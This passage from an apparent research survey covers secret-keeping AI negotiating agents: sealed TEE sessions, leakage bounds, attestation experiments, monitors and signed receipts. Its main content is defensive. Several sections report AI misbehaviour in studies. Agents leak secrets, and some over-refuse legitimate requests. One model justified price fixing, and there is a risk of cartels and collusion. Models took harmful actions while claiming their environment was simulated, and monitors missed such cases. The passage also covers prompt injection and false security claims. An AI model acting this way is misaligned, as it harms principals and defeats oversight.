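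But the customers' average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, a bigger loss than the shopkeeper's gain of 0.05. For example, a customer who values the item at 0.8 pays 1.0 over the two days instead of 0.9. A counterpart's offer to forget is therefore not necessarily a concession.

Forgetting can also be an aggressive tactic. In another example, a buyer who would pay up to $12,000 for a rug offers $4,000, and the seller asks for $10,000. Normally each side holds out for a while to appear stubborn. But if the seller sees the buyer take a pill that makes it forget how long they have been bargaining, the seller can no longer wear the buyer down. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the seller gives in and accepts $4,000. An agent that restarts with no memory after every round could gain the same advantage, so the principals should agree in advance on what each agent may forget and when.

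### What enforced non-use cannot cover

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) describes a session like the one in Stephenson and colleagues' model, in which the principals receive the final agreement after a deal but no transcript after a failure. They still learn that the negotiation failed. Suppose a battery maker tells its agent to buy any design that beats its own by at least 10% for less than $5 million. If the agent refuses, the company learns that the rival's design either falls short of that improvement or costs at least $5 million, which may help it decide whether to continue its own research. The refusal can also hurt the seller, because other buyers may hear that somebody inspected the invention and turned it down. Keeping the session's existence secret reduces this harm.

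A buyer can also choose instructions that make a refusal more revealing. If it tells its agent to reject any design that contains sodium and accept all others at the asking price, the buyer learns from a refusal that the design contains sodium. Limiting the instructions to an agreed template would make this harder.

Unlike a patent, enforced non-use does not stop anyone from inventing the same thing. A buyer that declined an invention may develop it independently a year later, as other researchers did with Google's hidden circuits. AI may make this more common. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open project that uses automated research to improve the same type of circuit. When this happens, the seller may suspect theft and could sue an honest buyer under a non-disclosure agreement. A signed record that only a refusal left the session would support the buyer's defence, to the extent that a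 court trusted the hardware.

Deleting the session protects the seller only if the deal fails, because after a sale the buyer has the information and can copy it or pass it on. A seller that licenses an invention for use in a single factory has to enforce that limit through a contract or a patent.

Copies of a secret in an agent's long-term memory are another danger. Many agents store records of their conversations, along with summaries that help them find information later. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in 50 chat histories, deleted the original records and then questioned the agents. They still recovered the codes from summaries in about 20% of cases, almost the same rate as before the deletion, so deleting the originals did not remove the copies in the summaries. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned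 records, deleting the affected summaries or blacking out the codes each reduced recovery to zero.

A trade secret is harder to search for than a code because it can survive in a paraphrase or in several harmless-looking facts. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) put 456 secrets into long simulated conversations, together with ordinary messages that implied each secret without stating it. After they deleted the messages that stated a secret, a language model given the remaining related messages could still identify it in 85–99% of cases. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a language model, lowered this to 39–76%. The test deliberately included many overlapping clues, and an attacker would not normally receive all the relevant messages in one place. But the agents' own memory search often missed the surviving clues, so questioning an agent is a poor test of whether it has forgotten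 a secret.

A sealed session can erase the secret without anyone having to work out which records contain it. The program gives the buyer's agent a temporary copy of whatever memory it needs and blocks it from writing to the original. If the negotiation fails, the program destroys the whole copy.

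## Limiting what a language model can let out

A sealed session destroys everything except the agreed result, but the language model that produces this result has read both sides' secrets and can reveal them in it. Suppose the agents agree on a price of 112 and the model adds a note that this is well within the buyer's budget. The seller now knows that it could have asked for more, even though the hardware worked correctly and every attestation is valid.

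The principals can restrict the result to a form that holds little information, which limits how much the model can reveal no matter what it does. Alternatively, they can allow freer text and train and supervise the model to keep secrets out of it. This permits richer results, but so far the only evidence that it works comes from tests.

### How secrets get into a model's output

An agent sometimes reveals a secret simply because the other side asks for it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a used-car sale in which the seller's agent is told to keep the $12,000 minimum price secret. When the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, the agent reveals it. Under pressure, the agent then accepts $11,500 and remarks that the seller seems "pretty motivated".

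Li and Shi tested 13 models on scenarios of this kind. Nine usually resisted the other side while still doing what their principals asked, but they leaked a withheld fact in 12% of conversations, and in 18% on a fresh set of scenarios. Three other models leaked in only 3% of conversations on the original set and 1% on the fresh set because they refused almost everything, including legitimate requests in 67% and 82% of conversations, respectively.

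*Loose Lips* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 4,410 dialogues between two agents and found that the more capable models leaked more. Leakage also rose as much as threefold when conversations grew from one turn to six, and negotiations usually take several turns.

A model can leak a secret without mentioning it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models a number to keep secret and then made unrelated requests. All eight refused to state the number when asked. But a model keeping a number secret tends to avoid it when producing other numbers, and a program trained on the model's replies can detect this. At its best, the program recovered every two-digit secret in the test from two of the models, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. Stricter instructions to keep the secret made that model leak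 more, because it avoided the number more consistently.

Open-ended writing leaked almost nothing in these tests, while requests for numbers as long as the secret leaked the most. This is a problem for negotiators, whose offers are usually numbers as long as their price limits. But a session that releases only one price gives the program much less information than several replies it can combine.

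### Counting the possible results

Nobody can reliably predict what a language model will write, but an ordinary program can stand between the model and the outside world and let through only results from an agreed list. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the length of this list then limits the leak, even if an attacker controls the model's every word:

most bits per result = log₂(number of permitted results)

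| Permitted result | Number of possible results | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Whole-number price from 0 to 127 | 128 | 7 bits |
| Price, delivery week and warranty, or "no deal" | 4,609 | 12.2 bits |
| Free-text contract of 1,000 tokens | 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ | About 16,600 bits |

The last row assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Text that reads naturally carries less, but still thousands of bits.

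A result with N possible values can multiply an observer's chance of guessing a secret on the first try by at most N. A yes or no can therefore at most double the chance of guessing a secret formula, which hardly matters if the chance was one in a billion. But a price from 0 to 127 can reveal a buyer's entire price limit if the limit is in the same range. If the seller manipulates the model into always charging the full limit, a buyer with a limit of 120 is charged 120, which is a valid price. Strict forms thus protect long documents much better than short numbers, although a single bit may still do serious harm if it reveals a fact in the document, such as a deadline. The bound also applies to each result separately, so ten sessions that each return a price in this range can release up to 70 bits about the same secret.

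The program can enforce the form with constrained decoding, which removes every token that would break the form before the model chooses the next one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes an agent system that ranks outputs by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. The system can then allow a yes or no derived from a confidential document to be sent to places where it would block free text from the same document. The ranking also limits manipulation. If the agent asks a separate model a yes-or-no question about a stranger's email, instructions hidden in the email can change only whether the agent receives a yes or a no.

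The count covers only the contents of the result. The result's timing and the sequence of the agent's visible actions can also reveal information, so the program still needs the fixed schedule and padding described earlier.

It also doesn't restrict what the agents tell each other inside the session. If the buyer's agent accidentally reveals that its limit is 120, the seller's agent can hold out for 120, and the buyer loses money even though nothing improper has left the machine. One way to avoid this is to give both sides' secrets to a single neutral model instead of using opposing agents.

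### A language model as the intermediary

Shumailov and colleagues proposed this in January 2025 under the name "trusted capable model environment". The model replaces the ideal intermediary. To compare their wealth, for example, two parties would agree on a model and a prompt to identify the larger number. They would also agree to allow only 32-bit integers as inputs and only "first" or "second" as answers.

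The proposal is meant for vaguer questions than this. Two research groups could submit descriptions of their unpublished projects and learn only whether they are competing. A regulator could have a model read a company's code and report only whether it stores customers' data unsafely.

Shumailov and colleagues set three requirements. The model must keep no state, so that nothing from one session can influence or leak into another. The flow of information must be fixed in advance, and the parties must be able to verify it. The model must also be trustworthy and capable enough for the task. As an extreme illustration, they imagine an open model built into a chip, which the parties X-ray and compare with its blueprints. The parties then seal the chip in a cage that blocks radio signals, allow it to answer only with a number from 1 to 10, and cut the power to wipe its memory. In practice, Shumailov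 and colleagues expect to use TEEs, and they say all three requirements are only partly achievable today.

They compare their approach with MPC and with zero-knowledge proofs:

| | Model as intermediary | MPC | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to | Loosely defined tasks and unstructured data | An exact function of several parties' secrets | One party convincing others of an exact statement |
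| What the parties trust | The model's ability and honesty, and its environment | Mathematical assumptions, limits on collusion, or both | The soundness and secrecy of the proof system |
| Communication | One round; grows with the input | Can grow more slowly than the input | Can be a single message of constant size |
| Computation | One run of the model | Grows with the circuit | Grows with the circuit |

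For small, exact tasks, cryptography is often more efficient than a language model, as well as safer. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies that want to know how many customer age groups they both target. With five age groups, the circuit needs only five AND gates and a little addition, which takes less computation than running a language model.

They call the guarantees of their own approach "heuristic", and they think this is partly unavoidable. Proving that an answer is correct requires an exact definition of the right answer, and a question in ordinary language often has none. An open model's published weights let both principals check the model, but they also let either principal practise attacks on a private copy before the session.

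The paper sketches how a model would handle several classic cryptographic problems but reports measurements for only one. In this problem, a prover knows how to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, and wants to convince a verifier of this without showing the colouring. The model must check the secret colouring and answer only yes or no. On 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 35% of the time. Its yes answers were right in 83% of cases, but it recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. These figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were correct, so always answering yes would have been right about twice as often.

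The result is weak evidence about today's models, which are far stronger. The prompt may also have lowered the score, because its instructions numbered the colours 1 to 3 but its example used 0, 1 and 2. The more lasting lesson is that the model wrote correct checking code more often than it checked colourings correctly. In the running example, a few lines of ordinary code should therefore compare the price limits, and the model should judge how much a longer warranty is worth.

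### The system that Duddu and He built

In September 2026 Duddu and He presented what they describe as the first working system of this kind. It runs a language model inside a TEE, with further defences against leaks through the output, and performs three tasks:

- It answers questions about one party's private document. In one example, the document is about the history of English and its owner wants to hide three names. Another party may ask which language people translated into West Saxon and learn that it was Latin.
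- It finds what several private sets have in common in meaning. Three parties with lists of drugs might learn that they all prescribe "anticoagulants and NSAIDs" without seeing each other's lists. This example also shows how hard such answers are to check, because one of the lists contains no anticoagulant. Its closest entry, clopidogrel, thins the blood in a different way.
- It answers questions from a private database without letting the host see which records matter. The model reads every record in a fixed order, makes a note of anything relevant and answers from its notes.

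The main defence against word-for-word leaks is latent adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a model to resist many hostile prompts. The latent version instead alters the numbers that pass between the model's layers. At each step, a search finds a small alteration that makes the model especially likely to reveal a secret, and training then teaches the model to withhold the secret despite the alteration. Because the search doesn't depend on particular wording, the model may also learn to resist prompts that nobody has thought of. Another part of the training keeps the model's general behaviour close to the original. Duddu and He train only an add-on equal to about 2% of the model's parameters.

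A model trained in this way may still paraphrase a secret, so a second language model checks every answer. If it finds no leak, the program releases the answer unchanged. Otherwise, the second model rewrites the answer to remove the secret and any hints about it, and tries to keep the useful part. If the program cannot read the result of the check, it treats the answer as a leak.

The TEE signs the model, inputs and answer. It also signs the monitor's verdict and any rewrite, and ties them to the answer. A principal can therefore confirm that the released text was checked, but not that the verdict was right.

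Batching reduces the work when many parties take part, because one signature can cover all of them. Suppose parties A, B, C and D each ask a question. The program hashes each party's question and answer, combines the four hashes in pairs, and combines the two results into one hash, which the hardware signs. To check its own answer, C needs only D's hash and the combined hash for A and B. None of the parties sees another's question.

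### What the tests found

Duddu and He tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B) and used Qwen3-8B as the monitor. They used public collections as the private data: 250 documents with 1,250 questions, 250 encyclopedia abstracts in 14 categories, and a database of 1,000 passages with 250 questions. Standard software marked the names, places, dates, email addresses and telephone numbers in these texts as secrets.

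The table shows how often an answer disclosed a secret, word for word or paraphrased. Two automated attack methods produced the hostile questions. The indirect questions tried to get the model to describe a secret or spell it out. Each range covers the three models.

| Task and type of question | Original model | After training | After training, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document, hostile | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
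| Document, indirect | 49–66% | 19–34% | 2–5% |
| Sets, hostile | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Sets, indirect | 15–64% | 10–14% | 3–4% |
| Database, hostile | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% |
| Database, indirect | 67–100% | 13–89% | 1–5% |

The original models' results show that a TEE alone gives little protection against a determined questioner. Training reduced leakage in most cases but sometimes increased it. On the database task, it raised gemma-2-9b's leakage from 67% to 89% for indirect questions and from 0% to 14% for ordinary ones. The monitor reduced these rates to 5% and 0%.

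The defences reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. Question-answering scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01 to 0.03, except for gemma-2-9b's score on the set task, which fell from 0.78 to 0.64. On general knowledge and common-sense tests, the models lost between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points.

The effect on speed was much larger. A model took 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question about a document, the monitor took another 8.6 seconds to check the answer, and a rewrite took 29.4 seconds more. Processing answers in batches of four cut the time for checking and rewriting from about 60 seconds per answer to 16. When several parties share one answer, as in the set task, the monitor has to check it only once.

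Having the model read the whole database cut an observer's chance of picking out a relevant record from 63% to 5%. But the model takes 2 to 3 seconds per record, so one pass through 1,000 records would take roughly half an hour to an hour. Duddu and He consider the method impractical for databases of more than 100,000 records. Oblivious RAM, described earlier, hides which records matter without reading all of them, although Duddu and He argue that any such method must read them all. But oblivious RAM needs an index to locate the record to fetch, whereas their model can judge each record's relevance by reading it.

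### Why a low leak rate is not a proof

As long as its assumptions hold, a security proof for MPC covers every attack a computer could carry out in a reasonable time, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas Duddu and He's figures cover only the attacks they tried. They describe their guarantees as empirical and say the true leakage is at least as high as they report, because the software that marked the secrets may have missed some.

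The attacks were also fairly limited. One of the two methods tried only three to five ready-made strategies on each question. Such tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

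Duddu and He ran one test with an attacker that tried to fool both the monitor and the model. After training, word-for-word leaks got past the monitor in at most 5% of attempts in eight of the nine combinations of task and model. In the ninth, apparently gemma-2-9b on the database task, the rate was 30%. They conclude that the system resists such attackers, but this seems too generous given the 30% rate.

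A more basic weakness of the test for paraphrased leaks is that the monitor and the judge that decided whether a released answer contained a leak were both copies of Qwen3-8B. The judge is likely to have missed any hint too subtle for the monitor, so the true rate of paraphrased leaks could be well above the 0 to 5% in the table. The monitor and judge also look only for what the text discloses. Fairoze and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one model's replies could detect which personal facts the model had been given far better than a judge that only read the replies.

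Bargaining is also harder than the tasks in these tests. Duddu and He removed questions whose correct answer overlapped with a secret, so the model could always answer fully without revealing one. But in a negotiation, the price has to depend on both sides' secret limits. The types of secret tested also did not include price limits or anything like a seller's eagerness to close.

Even a low leak rate is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. At 1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Response times could also help the attacker choose what to try next. Duddu and He report that a clean answer takes about 11 seconds and a rewritten one about 40, so a long wait shows that the question made the model say something the monitor considered secret. The program could prevent this by making every answer take the same total time.

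### Trained restraint and the options in between

Other researchers train agents to protect their principals. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a second model play the other side and try to reconstruct the principal's private facts from each reply. The agent earned a reward for making progress on its task and lost some of it for every fact the opponent recovered. In single exchanges, this cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in models with 8 billion parameters. The opponent did not learn during training, so a better interrogator might still succeed. Large commercial models also leak private facts. In one of the tests, GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget while negotiating a rental.

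Making an agent more guarded can also make it less useful. Li and Shi tried special instructions, two kinds of training and several models, and found that the changes that reduced leaks also tended to make agents refuse more legitimate requests. No version they tested had both the fewest leaks and the fewest such refusals.

Two methods put a mathematical limit on leakage without restricting the result to a short list. *DP-Fusion* (2025) runs a model once with the secrets and once without them, then blends the two predictions so that the secrets can shift each token's probabilities by only a set amount. A tighter limit gives more privacy but worse text. Because the limit applies to each token, the total possible leak grows with the length of the text. The method could suit a summary of a confidential document, but it is a poor way to set a price, because a price should depend strongly on the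 secrets.

Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that releases only statistics about many people. A language model inside a TEE reads people's conversations with AI tools and answers set questions, such as whether the user is frustrated. Only counts with added noise leave the system. Slides from a 2026 talk, published by USENIX, summarize the design as "Any prompt in" and a differentially private histogram out. The analyst can ask the model anything, because the noise hides each individual's contribution even if the model repeats every secret it reads. The method depends on combining many people's data, so it does not help the two sides of a single sale.

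Those two sides can still get much of the benefit of free text while keeping a strict limit. Inside the session, the model can read documents and weigh arguments at any length, but it can output only one of the 4,609 permitted results. Another model, which has never seen the secrets, then turns that result into a full contract. However long the contract is, it can reveal at most 12.2 bits about the secrets, because the result carries no more than that.

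The principals may also want to know why a negotiation failed. They could have the session output one of eight listed reasons, which would reveal at most three bits beyond the "no deal" itself. They should leave out any reason that gives away a deadline, such as "the seller cannot wait until week 6".

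## Checking that the agents act on the protection

A sealed session achieves little if the seller's agent refuses to describe the invention in it. The agent can also make the opposite mistake and describe the invention in an ordinary chat because someone told it the chat was secure. To avoid both mistakes, the agent has to know whether it is protected.

A language model cannot detect on its own whether it is running inside a TEE. It turns one block of text, called its context, into more text, and the calculation is the same inside a TEE as on an ordinary server. Any information it has about its surroundings comes from text that somebody put into the context. Stephenson and colleagues showed that, in theory, a seller does best to disclose everything in a sealed session, but only if its agent recognises that the session is sealed.

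### An experiment with ten models

In March 2026 Bottazzi and Park tested how models respond to different evidence of protection. Each model played an inventor's agent and received the same message from a buyer's agent, which asked for the invention's full technical details. The model's instructions summarised the argument for disclosing inside a TEE and told it to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. Only the description of its surroundings varied:

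- No protection: the instructions said that the agent was not in a TEE and that others might keep, watch or leak its messages.
- Bare claim: the instructions said that the agent was in a TEE that would erase the messages if no deal followed.
- Passing attestation: the instructions made the same claim and required the agent to call a verification tool, which reported a valid attestation.
- Failing attestation: the instructions were identical, but the tool reported a failure.

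Ten models answered five times for each of ten inventions under all four conditions, for 2,000 runs in total. A judge model compared every reply with a list of the invention's secret details and scored how much it revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| Model | No protection | Bare claim | Passing attestation | Failing attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
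| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
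| Mean | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

The bare claim raised average disclosure by almost half, and a passing attestation added only 0.023 to that. A failing attestation made all ten models disclose less than they did with no protection. This may be because a failed check contradicts the instructions and so suggests tampering, whereas the no-protection prompt openly describes an unsafe channel.

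A passing attestation had a small average effect on disclosure, but large effects in opposite directions on some individual models. Seven models disclosed more than they had on the bare claim, with the largest increase in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.237 to 0.640. Three disclosed less, including GPT-4o, whose disclosure fell by 0.531. GPT-4o disclosed nothing in at least half of its runs with a passing attestation. Bottazzi and Park scored only one reply per run, so GPT-4o may sometimes have reported the check first and left disclosing the invention for a later message.

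The earlier model of an invention sale gives an idea of how much the behavior behind these scores could reduce a seller's earnings. An invention worth 0.5 earns its seller 0.30 in a sealed session and 0.10 without a buyer. If the disclosure score were also the share of the value disclosed, an agent that behaved like Claude Opus 4.6 would earn its principal only 0.15 in a genuine session. An agent that behaved like GPT-5.2 and believed a false claim of protection would leave its principal with about 0.01.

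### When somebody says the room is secure

A buyer that wants the invention for free can claim that the session is secure. It might also fake the evidence, because the attestation reached the models as a few lines of text with entries such as "verified: true". *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes an attack in which a tool's output imitated further messages in the conversation. The agent concluded that its user had asked it to email a confidential plan to an outsider.

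Bottazzi and Park put the assurance in the agent's own instructions and did not test it as a claim made by the buyer. Models usually trust their instructions more than a stranger's message, so the same words from a buyer might have less effect, but other experiments suggest they would still have some. In *ConVerse* (2025), which tested agents in conversation with other agents, attempts to extract private information succeeded 64% of the time on average. Across all attacks, including attempts to trigger harmful actions, those with a plausible justification related to the task worked much better than those that plainly contradicted the user's goals.

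In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over groceries and used a judge model to rate how readily they believed claims they could not check. When only one side knew both price limits, the uninformed agents averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The informed agents were usually misleading, yet the uninformed ones got better prices because they opened with more aggressive offers and conceded less. Credulity may do more harm in the sale of an invention, since a seller's agent that believes one false assurance can reveal the whole invention in its next message.

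### How much weight the results can bear

Bottazzi and Park used invented attestation results instead of running a real TEE. This matters little for the models' replies, since a model sees only text in either case. A greater weakness is that they treat how much a model discloses as a measure of how secure it believes the session is. A cautious agent might believe the session is secure and still disclose only an outline at first, to see whether the buyer is serious. The instructions also warned that real TEEs are imperfect, which is a good reason to hold something back.

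Disclosure also depends on who the recipient seems to be. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) reports that, across 3,464 interactions, the odds of a model leaking personal data were 3.7 times as high when the recipient appeared to be an AI agent rather than a human. Every recipient in a sealed session is an AI agent, so a model may talk freely there for reasons unrelated to the TEE.

No replication on later models appears to have been published. Related tests suggest that newer models still differ widely and that their instructions strongly affect their behavior. In *Trilemma* (2026), seven open-weight models held a private preference while working in a group of agents. They disclosed it in 71% of cases without a confidentiality instruction, 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strict one. *SwarmLeak* (2026) reports that a written confidentiality policy was much less successful when another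 agent actively tried to extract the information. A single attacker got protected information out of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 99.4% of runs and out of GLM 5.2 in 0.6%.

A model's statement that it believes it is protected is not conclusive evidence that it does. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed incidents in which its Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that it should not have based strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements. An agent trying to close a sale might show a similar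 bias when interpreting evidence about a sealed session.

### Protected talks in Diplomacy

Bottazzi and Park ran this experiment because of an earlier test in which language models played Diplomacy, a board game where players negotiate alliances in private and nothing depends on chance. The secrets were the players' planned moves. In one version, the game erased a conversation unless it ended in a formal pact. Bottazzi and Park expected players who could talk safely to form more and stronger alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly.

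The published account is one paragraph and a link to the code. It omits the number of games, which models played and how Bottazzi and Park measured alliance strength, so the result is at most a reason to investigate further.

They suspect that the players did not understand that they were protected. But players who had overlooked the protection should have behaved as before, and in the later experiment a claim of protection alone made models more open. The erasure itself could have changed the players' behavior, because Diplomacy players build trust through informal promises over many turns, and a rule that deletes every conversation without a formal pact would also delete those promises.

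### Taking the decision away from the model

If ordinary code checks attestations before the model receives any secret, the principal does not need a model that can judge them. *AgentSecBench* (2026) distinguishes an instruction, which a model may misread or ignore, from a boundary that software enforces. *AgentCrypt* (2025) uses software to enforce access rights. Even if an attacker tricks the agent into treating them as the system administrator, the software still checks the cryptographic key behind the request and refuses the data.

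*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a protocol in which the user's computer checks the TEE's attestation before sending private messages to a language model. In a sale, the seller's program would likewise withhold the invention until every check described earlier had passed. Even a model as prone to disclosure as GPT-5.2 could not reveal the invention after a failed attestation, because it would not have received it.

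The agent that arranges the session must not have the secret either. Otherwise a buyer could persuade it to reveal the invention in an ordinary chat before any check takes place. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found that marking a document as confidential does not reliably stop leaks.

This solves the problem of disclosing too much, but an agent like Claude Opus 4.6 could still withhold most of the invention after the code had confirmed that the session was safe. The principals can avoid this by having the session program give the invention file directly to the buyer's agent, so the seller's agent only has to bargain over the price.

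The code can still approve the wrong thing. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes a program that encrypts a user's prompts so that only an attested machine can read them. Bednar's audit of the AI service behind it found that one protected machine assembled its software at start-up instead of running a fixed version whose hash a user could check. In the WhatsApp audit mentioned earlier, Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them serious. A principal therefore needs audits of both the checking program and the session program, but auditing code is a more familiar job than predicting how a model will interpret a message.

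### What disappears with the transcript

When a sealed session erases the agents' conversation, it also erases the evidence of how they reached the result. Suppose the buyer in the running example, whose limit is 120, learns that its agent has agreed to pay 118. The price is within the limit, but the buyer cannot tell whether its agent bargained well, misunderstood an offer or colluded with the seller's agent.

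Agents make mistakes that only a transcript would explain. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a buyer's agent built on GPT-5.1 accepted a price of $55 for an item worth $41.40 to it, even though it knew this. A safeguard written in code blocked the trade. In another negotiation, a seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely said that 26 was below its cost, and the buyer's agent used this claim in its reasoning. A price check would miss that error if the final price was within the buyer's limit. Albayaydh and Zhao report an agent that added "ACCEPT" to its own counter-offer, and others that split the difference because it sounded fair.

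Collusion is harder to detect than error because the agents have a reason to make the result look normal. ARIA warns that agents with cryptographic skills might form cartels against humans. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 justified price fixing in a business simulation, although it had earlier called it unethical. If the agents of two competing sellers agreed on prices in a sealed session, a regulator would have no conversation to examine.

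### Signed receipts

A receipt is a signed record of something an agent did, and its value depends on who holds the signing key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software around the model runs each tool and signs the result. The model never has the key, so it cannot invent a tool result and attach a valid receipt. *InterSAGE* (2026) also links its entries in a chain, so nobody, including an attacker who has taken over the model, can change an earlier entry without breaking the chain.

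An agent's operator could still falsify such records if it controlled the software that signs them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent contacts sign a receipt instead. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log. If a buyer's agent made a payment, for example, the bank would sign a receipt that neither the agent nor its operator could forge. But an action that avoids participating services leaves no receipt, and a dishonest service can sign a false one. This is a particular problem if the only witness is the other side's agent.

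Agents can also use signed records to support claims they make to each other. In *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a message such as "the tests passed" carries log entries from a system that the sender cannot control. Ordinary code then marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed in about a millisecond. The code accepted 10 of 712 false messages, while plain Agent2Agent, which has no such check, accepted all of them. All 10 cited outdated evidence, such as a test passed before a change broke the software. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test set, so other attacks may succeed more often. The sender also chooses which records to show, so it can leave out unfavourable ones.

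For the sale at 118, a receipt could prove which program and model ran, that the buyer had authorised up to 120, and that both sides received the same result. It could not show that the seller would have taken 101. The session could add a hash of the conversation, but the hash would be useful only if somebody kept a copy to compare with it, which would undermine the promise to erase everything.

### An auditor inside the session

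The principals can have a model examine the conversation before the program erases it. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes a protocol for monitoring conversations with AI systems that would suit this purpose. The monitor and the monitored party both sign a list of permitted questions, so neither can add one alone. An open-source model then answers the questions inside an attested TEE.

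Two principals could agree to ask an auditor whether either agent accepted an offer by mistake, and whether either gave in after a message that had nothing to do with the deal. Each yes-or-no answer would reveal at most one bit. Such an auditor could also help researchers repeat Bottazzi and Park's experiment in a real TEE. Bottazzi and Park left open how to score replies that nobody outside the TEE can read, but a judge model inside it could read them and release only the score. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it would reveal less than seven bits.

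The auditor can be wrong, and the agents it examines may mislead it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its incidents, the ones that reviewed a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Claude Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. An agent could likewise hide an arrangement by giving plausible reasons for its concessions throughout the conversation. Simple checks, such as whether the price is within both limits, should therefore stay in ordinary code.

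### Rehearsals with dummy secrets

Before the real negotiation, the principals can run the same program and model on made-up inventions and price limits. They can keep and read every transcript, because nothing in it is secret. They can also try all four of Bottazzi and Park's conditions and have the buyer's agent make the false claim of security that the original experiment left out.

A common method is to plant a unique string in the dummy documents and search the agent's output for it. If the string appears, the agent has leaked information. But *AgentSecBench* cautions that exact markers do not catch every leak, and an agent could describe an invention fully without repeating the string.

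The rehearsal also has to resemble the real setting. *ClawSafety* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker tried to extract 40 planted strings by email. The agent leaked all 40 when its simulated colleagues had names, but only 19 when the researchers replaced the names with job titles. In the same study, attacks became more effective as conversations grew to about 40 turns, so a short test can make an agent look safer than it is. A model may also behave differently if it notices that the secrets are fake. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

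Even a good rehearsal only lets the principals estimate how often the agents leak secrets. If 300 independent runs produce no leak, the principals can be 95% confident that the true leak rate under those conditions is below about 1%, but the runs don't show whether the real session leaked. The estimate also applies only to the model they tested. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing or upgrading a model can change how the agent negotiates without any visible sign in the protocol. In a sealed session, the principals can compare the model's attested hash with the hash of the model they tested, and repeat the tests if the two differ.

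## Choosing and deploying a protocol

Two principals with secrets to protect can use one of these protocols, but sometimes a lawyer or a signed agreement would work better. In most cases, they can decide by answering five questions.

### Five questions to ask first

1. Can the principals write their question as a small, fixed function? If so, they should use MPC for numbers and PSI for lists. If answering it means reading documents or weighing arguments, cryptography is too slow, which leaves a sealed session, a human intermediary or a confidentiality agreement.
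2. How much is the secret worth to the other side, and for how long? A sealed session suits a secret that is worth less to a thief than the cost and risk of attacking the hardware. A secret that must last for decades also needs encryption that will last as long.
3. How often will the parties meet? Frequent negotiations justify the cost of building a protocol, but each answer adds to what the other side knows.
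4. Whom do both sides already trust? A shared lawyer, exchange or trade association can replace a protocol or run part of one.
5. How long can they wait? A price comparison takes a few network messages, a sealed session takes seconds or minutes once the model has loaded, and a large search under MPC can take hours. Reviewing the software beforehand may take much longer than any of these.

An opponent can record messages now and decrypt them once quantum computers are powerful enough. A price limit for this month's purchase will be worthless by then, but a customer list or a chemical process may still be valuable. For long-lived secrets, the principals need a protocol based on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The Diffie–Hellman form of PSI does not meet this requirement, because a powerful enough quantum computer could recover a party's secret exponent, and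 the opponent could then test guesses about that party's list.

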